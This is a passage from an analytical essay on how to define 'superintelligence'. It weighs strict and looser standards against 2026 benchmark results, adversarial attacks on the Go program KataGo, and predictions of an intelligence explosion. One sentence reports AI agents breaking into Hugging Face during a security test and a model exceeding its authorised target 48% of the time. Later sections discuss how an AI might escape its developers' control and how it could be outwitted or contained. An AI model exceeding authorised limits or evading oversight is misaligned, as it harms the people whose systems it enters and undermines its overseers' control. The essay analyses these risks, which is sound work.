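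Established usage is another reason to prefer the strict standard, because I. J. Good and Bostrom set out the strict idea decades before anyone applied the word to uneven systems. A word's parts don't settle its meaning, as "butterfly" shows, so people who argue against the strict standard because "super" just means "above" have a weak argument.

Chalmers has a version of the squirrel case that applies to the appeal to usage. Suppose both speakers intend to use "go round" as their community does, and the community uses it in only one way. Then one of them is wrong. Chalmers still calls the dispute verbal, because they disagree about the squirrel only because they disagree about the phrase. Similarly, Ben might be wrong about English without being wrong about System J. Usage can also change, as Turing expected it to, and usage of "superintelligence" is already divided. Respecting usage helps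 avoid misunderstandings, but that is only a practical reason.

A better argument is that some categories support more predictions than others. With 20 domains, a strict standard that allows at most one exception permits only 21 patterns (no exception, or one of the 20), so someone who hears the label knows nearly everything about where the system is strong. If a looser standard requires great strength in just three domains, 1,140 different sets of three would qualify, and the listener can't tell from the label whether the system is good at chemistry or at persuasion.

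Defenders of the linguistic view can accept all of this. It shows that superintelligence<sub>1</sub> is the more informative category, which anyone can say using the marked words. Chalmers discusses the passage in *Moby-Dick* where Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish while listing its lungs and warm blood. Ishmael need not disagree with Linnaeus about the animal, though a biologist will find "mammal" more useful. But the strict category may stay empty. If no system ever qualifies, it won't help anyone predict what a real machine will do, whereas the looser category will at least include machines like System J.

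### Values in the definition

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that there is no neutral definition of intelligence for people to agree on before they start measuring it. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like "health", it both describes and evaluates. Defining it therefore requires deciding which behavior is worth having. OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work is one such choice. Another is a proposed test in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which treats physical skill as part of the goal.

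Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that even definitions meant to be neutral include values. Morris and colleagues presented their Levels of AGI as a common language for comparing systems. But they left out physical tasks without explaining why, though such tasks are no harder to test. They also wanted benchmarks to reflect what people value beyond money, even where this is harder to measure. In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that sharing a contested term can create an "illusion of consensus". Chalmers calls this verbal *agreement*, in which people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. For example, two ministers could both promise to prevent superintelligence, even though one of them would happily approve System J.

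On the linguistic view, banning the word "superintelligence" helps bring these values into the open. "Judging people matters as much as proving theorems" is a claim about values, and people can discuss it without using the word, as Ada and Ben did.

However, the capability profile that two people agree on in the linguistic view may already reflect value judgments, because someone had to choose its domains and decide what counts as doing well in them. System J's profile has no row for comforting the bereaved, so Ada and Ben can agree about all five rows without noticing that they disagree about what is missing. This doesn't refute the linguistic view, since they can always add rows, but it does mean that agreement on a profile is never quite as complete as the view assumes.

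### New words, specific capabilities or no word at all

Some people who worry about an AI takeover have stopped trying to preserve the meaning of "superintelligence" and now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. They expect most systems people want to discuss in the near future to be superintelligent in some weaker sense. A clumsy phrase is less likely to change meaning because fewer people will want to adopt it.

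Whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends on its opponent's defences as well as its own abilities. The same AI might overwhelm a country with poor computer security and fail against one with good defences. Another suggested term, "takeover-capable AI", makes this dependence clearer. Advertisers could also stretch any new term, as they might stretch "superintelligence".

Naming specific capabilities is closer to what Chalmers recommends. He would have people say what role they want X to play and then see what can play it, instead of asking what X is. Toner suggests several milestones that could replace "AGI", such as AI that is as adaptable as humans, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She also recommends describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

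*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, singles out three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. System J's skill in programming and biology would probably give it the first two, but it might not manage the third because it is so bad at noticing its own errors. A security official would find this assessment much more useful than a yes or no on whether System J is a superintelligence.

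The list omits persuasion, though, so it would miss a machine that could talk its way past any guard but couldn't write a computer virus. The terms on a list can also be disputed. "Fully autonomous" research could mean that no human touches the code, or that no human chooses the questions either. Chalmers proposes repeating the test on the new phrase, in the hope that people will eventually reach words they all understand in the same way.

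The most drastic remedy is to abandon the word "superintelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop it because they reject the whole scale from narrow AI upwards. One critic would replace it with "super-equipped intelligence", arguing that predictions of superintelligence describe familiar thinking with more speed, more memory and more copies. According to this critic, every mind deals with its constraints in one of eight ways, and greater power can improve how a mind uses them but can't add a ninth. On this view, the danger is a familiar kind of error at great scale and speed, which engineers can study, and people have less reason to be fatalistic.

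This proposal depends on a substantive theory of how minds work, so it isn't really about words. The new name will mislead people if the theory is wrong, and the strict standard is unaffected even if the theory is right, because Good and Bostrom ask how well a system performs, not whether it thinks in a new way. A machine that beat everyone at everything through familiar operations would meet both of their standards. The word "equipped" also invites other inferences, such as that somebody could take the equipment away.

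### Is "superintelligence" a more useful word than "AGI"?

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to discuss specific capabilities rather than "AGI", a term they say is not very useful, but they keep "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. They object to "AGI" because AI progress is jagged, so there is no clear moment at which AGI arrives. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes.

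The same complaint seems to apply to superintelligence, since a jagged system could meet a looser standard years before it met the strict one.

The strict standard avoids most of this problem, because a system doesn't qualify until its weak domains have caught up. But the standard's wording varies between "virtually all tasks" and "nearly all cognitive tasks", and a machine that can't fold clothes has a deficit under the first phrase but perhaps not under the second.

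But a strict definition of AGI would have the same advantage. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, requires full marks in all ten abilities, so it sets an endpoint at least as clear. The problem is therefore that people use many incompatible definitions of AGI, and "superintelligence" is the better term only as long as people keep to its strict definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues could also defend the difference by predicting fast progress. They think superintelligence would probably emerge from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happened very fast, a system might meet the stricter definition within months of meeting the looser one, and the choice between them would have little practical effect. But a slower recursion would leave a long period in which a system met only the looser definition.

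Toner also prefers "superintelligence" to "AGI", but for a different reason. She compares both terms to fuzzy clouds, which are useful to point at from a distance but not once you are inside them. She thinks AI has already entered the AGI cloud, while superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction.

How far away superintelligence is depends on the standard, though. Toner describes superintelligence as AI that is far smarter than humans in "most or all ways". System J is far ahead in three of five domains, which meets the standard of "most" but not "all". A machine like System J would therefore be inside the cloud, and people would argue about superintelligence as they now argue about AGI. One of Toner's readers doubts that the word will stay useful even for now, because they have already seen odd and misleading definitions begin to circulate.

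## Do existing AI systems meet either standard?

No AI system known in December 2026 meets the strict standard, but the best systems meet several of the looser standards. Like System J, they are extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming. Their weaknesses are harder to describe, because the best-known examples keep going out of date. On one test, a huge gap between AI and humans in March 2026 had almost disappeared by September.

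### Mathematics, programming and security

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. The best AI score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Epoch's corrected set has 43 problems, so Astra missed about one.

Astra matched many specialists in their own subjects, which probably no single mathematician could do. This score doesn't show that Astra surpasses mathematicians as a group, though. A benchmark needs known answers, so somebody had already solved every problem.

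Open problems are better evidence, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof from OpenAI that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors. Some of the listed results are only candidates, such as attempted refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

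As examples from programming, Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and an AI that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

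If a few vast strengths are enough, one can make a good case that these systems are superintelligent. But the strengths belong to different systems. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was unreleased when OpenAI published the manuscripts, and OpenAI lets only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber. Someone who lists everything "AI" can do may be describing a combination of abilities that no single system has.

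No leading public model dominates its rivals. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, but eighth on Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on Arena, 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2. A lead of that size means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time.

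### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The designers wanted games that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that were easy for humans. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

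A player's score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks for that level.

The best AI models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By July, The Decoder was reporting 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, up from a previous record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see.

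ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so memory mattered more than extra reasoning.

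OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

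Careless comparisons exaggerated Astra's progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's score on the same harness, 62.7%.

Both of Astra's scores are informative. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the adapter is closer to the conditions for the human players, who didn't forget their reasoning after every move. It also adds no knowledge of the games. A shrewd colleague who screens System J's visitors supplies an ability that System J lacks, whereas the adapter only lets Astra keep its own thoughts. It therefore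 seems fair to credit the higher score to Astra and its usual software together. (This shows that Astra can remember what it needs for the length of a game, but not that it could do so over months of work.)

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%. If that is about right, even Astra's lower score was above the human average, although OpenAI has an interest in the estimate and the two figures may not cover the same games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

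By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to learn unfamiliar games. Other recent models still fail almost completely. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, though it scored 89% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which uses static puzzles. So learning unfamiliar games is no longer a deficit of the best AI systems, but it remains a severe one for many others.

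ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is an AGI. The test games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra is also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 a game plus $5 for each one they completed. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* suggests that a machine should have to match a human who uses the same energy and space. Astra would probably fail that test badly, since ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. But the usual definitions of superintelligence don't mention cost, and a machine could outwit every human even if it used vastly more energy.

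### What the best systems still do badly

Some faults of earlier models have largely disappeared. Those models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" partly because language models receive text in chunks rather than single letters. Models that reason before answering can spell the word out first or write code to count the letters, so this fault is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Perception has improved too, though unevenly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent called SARBLOH that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels of ARC-AGI-3. On the levels it cleared, it typically used about three quarters as many actions as the human baseline. The paper concludes that perception, not planning, determines how well an agent does. ARC Prize noticed a similar pattern in frontier models, which usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand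 a game. A score of 60% may therefore combine quick success on some levels with complete failure on others.

Language models also make mistakes with pictures. In the Leiter Reports discussion, one contributor cited a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The drawings were good, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor blamed the way companies had added vision to models built for text, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. That exchange dates from early 2026, so the newest models may already do better.

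Hallucination, meaning confident false statements, is on Schneider's list of machine weaknesses and is harder to dismiss. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a study in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models usually gave a confident answer, even if the material was explicit that the facts were uncertain. System J has the same fault. The study is from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. OpenAI's more recent warning about its mathematical manuscripts suggests that even a model capable of original proofs can't reliably identify which of its proofs are wrong.

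AI agents have also struggled with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model. Still, research is an important domain, and this weakness doesn't depend on a trick question.

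Reliability may be a weakness even where a model's best work is excellent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled human needs. In November 2025, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of work, the 80% figure would be about an hour and a half. METR's estimate is much lower, which suggests that something besides length makes tasks hard for the model, so it fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but a high figure at 50% is still weak evidence of how reliable they are on short ones.

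The social ability of AI systems is mixed. In a March 2025 test, people who exchanged messages with GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. But a contributor to Leiter Reports says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than judges, because they are trained on written rulings, which leave out some of the reasons behind the decisions.

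An AI system's bad behaviour doesn't always show a deficit in intelligence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model stays within its authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol may have misunderstood the limits, or understood and ignored them. Only a misunderstanding would be a deficit in intelligence under the distinction Yudkowsky and Soares draw between prediction and steering.

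The evidence shows that existing AI systems don't meet the strict standard. A system fails that standard if it only equals the best humans in an important domain, and the research agents did worse than the best humans. It is less clear that the newest systems have serious deficits, because most ordinary people couldn't have written those research papers either. Overconfidence is a better candidate for a serious deficit, since ordinary people recognised uncertainty better than the 2025 models did.

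### The claim that superintelligence is already here

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), reprinted in Asia Times, that existing AI already qualifies because of how its abilities combine. Computers had superhuman speed and memory long before 2022, but they lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise complex patterns. Language models added these at roughly human level, so an AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once.

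Smith accepts that AI is jagged, but says that humans are too. He claims that chimpanzees have better working memories than people and that his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, yet nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent. He also suspects that AI may never get much better than people at intuition, judgement or conversation, because people may already be close to the best possible. He says that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but asking him where to have lunch is like asking any fairly smart person.

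Smith's evidence came from early 2026 and looks modest now. AI had helped settle about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, mostly by finding relevant published work. In at least two cases, a model had found an original proof with little human help. Tao compared AI's contributions to those of a junior co-author. Smith also describes an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 tested 6,000 combinations of ingredients per round. A human researcher might test 20 to 30 in a good month, and would need 17 to 25 years to complete one round at that rate. Much of the laboratory's speed came from its robots rather than from GPT-5's thinking.

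Later results have strengthened Smith's conclusion but weakened one of his predictions. He suggests that humans may find patterns in sparse data about as well as possible. ARC-AGI-3 tests a very similar skill, and Astra learned the benchmark's games with about half as many actions as the human baseline.

One objection is that Smith's argument also applies to a person with an ordinary computer. A historian with a search engine in 2021 had human-level reasoning, a vast memory and very fast calculation, but nobody called the pair a superintelligence. Smith could reply that the historian still had to read everything at human speed, whereas a language model reasons as fast as it recalls and calculates. This difference is real, but relying on it brings his view close to Bostrom's idea of speed superintelligence, a mind that may be quite ordinary apart from its speed.

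Another objection is that scientists who work with AI still choose the problems, check the results and correct mistakes that no human colleague would make. If an AI exceeded humans in everything that matters, the scientists' help would add nothing. This is a good argument that existing systems fail the strict standard, but Smith doesn't claim that they meet it, and he says that AI lacks permanent autonomy and long-term memory. He and a defender of Bostrom could agree about everything these systems can and can't do, so they disagree mostly about what "superintelligence" means.

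### Human-level intelligence as a lower bar

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the more cautious argument in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

Chen and colleagues assess three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues claim only that current models meet the first two, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third, since few humans achieve it.

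They explicitly treat superintelligence as a higher standard than artificial general intelligence, which in their view need not exceed human abilities. Chen says that people often confuse the two. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still deny that any existing system is superintelligent.

Their main argument for excusing weaknesses also fails under the strict standard. They point out that no individual can do every cognitive task, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine. That is reasonable when the machine is compared with one ordinary person, but the strict standard compares it with the best specialists in each domain. A machine that is worse at diplomacy than the best diplomats falls short in that domain, even if those diplomats are poor at algebra.

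Critics deny that AI has reached even the lower bar. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how flexible and reliable a system is in the real world, partly because companies train their models on similar questions. They also say that similar answers can come from very different processes. A contributor to Leiter Reports makes a related point by imagining a machine that could answer anything by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and says nobody would call it intelligent.

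The complaint about benchmarks has weakened somewhat since then. Companies could not have trained their models on the answers to open problems, and ARC Prize keeps many of its games private. The look-up table is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour alone. It matters less for most definitions of superintelligence, because Good, Bostrom and Chalmers define it by how well a system performs. It also has little bearing on language models, which solve problems that no table could have contained when their makers trained them.

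*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer. It notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term that has acquired demanding definitions of its own. ARC Prize, for example, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Another contributor to Leiter Reports doubts that "an LLM" is a single thing. GPT-5 in two different conversations might count as one mind or two, and the contributor thinks marketing largely determines where the lines are drawn. This problem is more serious for superintelligence than for human-level intelligence, because a thousand copies of a model may do far more than one, just as the software around Astra can raise a score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Anyone who claims that a system surpasses humans therefore has to specify what counts as part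 of the system.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest experiment on strengths and weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The program KataGo normally plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

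Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, which makes them good against opponents in general. The attacking program instead learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore search for moves that worked against KataGo, even if they were bad against a sensible player.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Go players objected that it worked only because of computer scoring rules, and that KataGo would have won under the usual human rules. The researchers then gave KataGo a defence against that trick and trained a new attacker.

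The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost the whole ring at once. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% of games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be superhuman.

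But the attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. Since the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the world's best professionals, no single scale of playing strength can rank these players.

People could also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He made distracting moves elsewhere on the board while he closed the circle, and said that a human opponent would have found the danger quite easy to spot.

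KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each one:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that contain the trap | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

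The defences often stopped attacks the developers already knew about but failed against new ones, even though most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured, which a human player can grasp after losing once.

The experiments show that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose one opponent in a thousand knows the trick and always wins, while KataGo beats everyone else. KataGo wins 99.9% of its games, but if the trick became popular, its win rate would fall sharply even though KataGo hadn't changed. Its results against professionals were evidence of superhuman play, but only against people who weren't looking for this weakness.

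Like Stockfish, KataGo fails Arbital's test, because humans can predict its mistakes. But Stockfish can misjudge a chess position without losing the game, while KataGo's mistake made it lose almost every game in which an informed opponent set the trap.

### How far the lesson carries over to general systems

General AI systems differ from KataGo in ways that could make them harder to exploit. The copy of KataGo in these experiments learned nothing between games, so the same trap kept working. A system that remembered its defeats could recognise the trap after losing to it twice. It could also reason in words about what its opponent was trying to do, or ask another program to check its position. The attacker needed a vast number of practice games against KataGo, which is freely available. A company that kept its model private and watched for odd behaviour could make such practice much harder.

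Go was an easy case for the defenders, however, because it has a small board, exact rules and a clear winner, and developers can generate as many practice games as they like. The defenders knew what kind of attack to expect and still lost most of the games. A system that deals with the public faces a much wider range of possible tricks, and its developers may not even notice when one works, because there is no final score to show it.

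The domain also affects whether anyone looks for a weakness. In mathematics, no opponent gains by exploiting one, so Astra's results would stand even if some peculiar question could reliably confuse it. Negotiation and computer security are more like Go, because the other side gains by finding a weakness and can then teach it to others. In those domains, a high average against unprepared people is not enough to show that a system surpasses humans. Testers would need to let skilled people study the system, practise against it and share what they learn, as Pelrine did before his 14 wins.

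## Which claims about superintelligence survive if serious deficits are allowed?

People who write about superintelligence usually predict what it would do. It might design its own successors, outwit anyone who tried to control it, understand what people really wanted, or destroy them. Most of these writers had the strict standard in mind. Each prediction depends on a particular ability, which a system that meets only a looser standard may lack.

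### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" comes almost directly from his definition. In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at designing machines.
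4. So it could design even better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps. Step 4 is plausible for at least one generation, because people built the first machine and that machine is a far better designer than they are.

The looser standard removes step 1. A system far ahead of humans in law, music and persuasion might be useless at designing computers, so calling it superintelligent doesn't imply that an intelligence explosion will follow. Predicting one would also require evidence that the system is good at AI research. System J has the necessary mathematics and programming skills, but its failure to notice its own mistakes could hold it back.

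Even under the strict standard, Good was too confident in writing that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable. The tenth successor is then about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, no successor is ever 2.4 times as capable as the first machine. Both sequences start with a 50% gain, so a single impressive successor would be weak evidence of an explosion.

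A deficit can also slow the process down. Suppose people need 100 weeks to design a new AI, and System J can do 90 weeks' worth of the work 100 times faster. People still do the other ten weeks' work, deciding which surprising results are real, at their usual speed. The project then takes 10.9 weeks, so it is about nine times faster rather than 100 times. If System J did that last part itself at a fifth of human speed, the project would take 50.9 weeks and be only about twice as fast.

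If the new AI is another 100 times faster at the same 90% of the work but no better at the rest, the next project takes just over ten weeks, about six days less. Improving the system's strengths further can't bring the time below ten weeks, so the process speeds up again only when some generation gets better at the weak part. A new design every ten weeks instead of every two years would still be an enormous change. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar in the wider economy, where any cognitive tasks that still needed humans would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

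Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". For that to be true, the machine has to out-invent people in every field, not just in machine design. System J could discover new medicines and still leave people to invent better ways of settling disputes. It could make Good's claim true indirectly by designing a successor without its deficits, but a system can meet the looser standard without being able to do that.

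People who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Neither standard guarantees docility, which depends on the machine's goals.

### Could people outwit it?

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency is a more precise version of the claim that nobody could outwit a superintelligence. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient if people can neither predict its errors nor think of a better plan than the agent's.

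Efficiency depends on whom the agent is up against. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because if it makes a strange move, the player has almost certainly missed something. But a grandmaster with hours to study the position may find a mistake. Efficiency also depends on the domain. Busy stock markets are close to efficient at setting prices, but a market doesn't choose strategies, so it can't be used to design a nuclear power station.

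Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing an efficient agent as a time machine instead of a mind. If the goal is paperclips, the machine outputs whatever action leads to the most paperclips. This picture discourages people from expecting the agent to be stubborn or vain in ways they could exploit.

A system is impossible to outwit only if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain an opponent could use. The strict standard more or less guarantees this. The looser standard guarantees it at most in the system's strong domains, and a contest can move outside those. For example, operators who could never find a flaw in System J's code could still deceive it about why they want it to move to a different computer.

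One reader of Arbital's page argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The argument assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. It would then already have predicted and corrected any error that people could predict. The argument is valid, but System J doesn't satisfy the second assumption. It is worse than most adults at noticing its own errors, so people can learn about biases that it doesn't know it has.

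Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a potentially superintelligent system could have weaknesses that people can exploit. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a lasting flaw in how a system makes decisions, which developers can introduce through design or training. The flaw causes failures in unusual situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

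In one of Casper's examples, an agent chooses between two boxes. Another player uses the agent's program to predict which box it will pick, then puts a $1 loss in that box and a $3 prize in the other. The agent uses causal decision theory, which recommends the choice that will cause the best outcome. Since the boxes are already full, the agent treats their contents as fixed. If it thinks the prize is in box A with probability *p*, it expects to gain 4*p* − 1 dollars from A and 3 − 4*p* dollars from B. At least one of these is always $1 or more, so the agent keeps choosing to play, even though it loses $1 each time.

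An AI's developers have its program, so they could set up this game. Casper requires the flaw to be stable because a system that learned from its losses would soon stop playing. But a system with a stable flaw might do brilliantly for years if nobody offered it the boxes.

Casper's hypothesis is compatible with the claim that nobody could outwit a superintelligence, because the two use different standards. Under Arbital's definition, a system with an Achilles heel that people could predict would not be a superintelligence. Casper makes the factual claim that a very successful agent can still have such a weakness. KataGo is a real, if narrow, example, since it beat nearly everyone until somebody found a strategy that exploited its weakness.

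Casper also suggests that people could use some of these weaknesses to contain a dangerous system, for example by offering it bets that make it lose resources. This would work only if the system were willing to give up what it lost. Criminals could also exploit the same weakness, and Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can be copied perfectly, so a trick that works on one copy should work on all of them. Some weaknesses, such as writing bad poetry, don't make a system any easier to switch off.

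### Small errors in long plans

A slightly unreliable system may fail at a long plan even if it performs each step better than any human. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the system succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. Correction makes a huge difference:

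| How the system handles its errors | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No correction | 37% |
| Catches and fixes half of them | 61% |
| Catches and fixes nine in ten | 90% |
| Takes a majority vote of three copies with independent errors | 97% |
| Takes a majority vote of three copies with identical errors | 37% |

Good had noticed something similar about the brain, which works extremely well even though its neurons aren't fully reliable. He attributed this partly to redundancy, but redundancy might not help System J, because its copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

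The number of attempts matters too. A system with a 37% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A system looking for a new proof can fail in private and start again, but one trying to escape from its developers' control may alert them the first time it fails and never get a second attempt. So an error rate that would hardly matter in mathematics could be a serious obstacle to a secret plan. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because the people guarding the system also make mistakes.

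### Would it understand what people meant?

In some well-known stories, a superintelligence follows an instruction in a horrifying way, such as putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, when told to make people happy. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that such stories are incoherent because the machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it thinks benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore quotes a similar complaint from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about an AI that is clever enough to control the galaxy and fill it with tiny smiley faces, but can't tell a smiley face from a human one.

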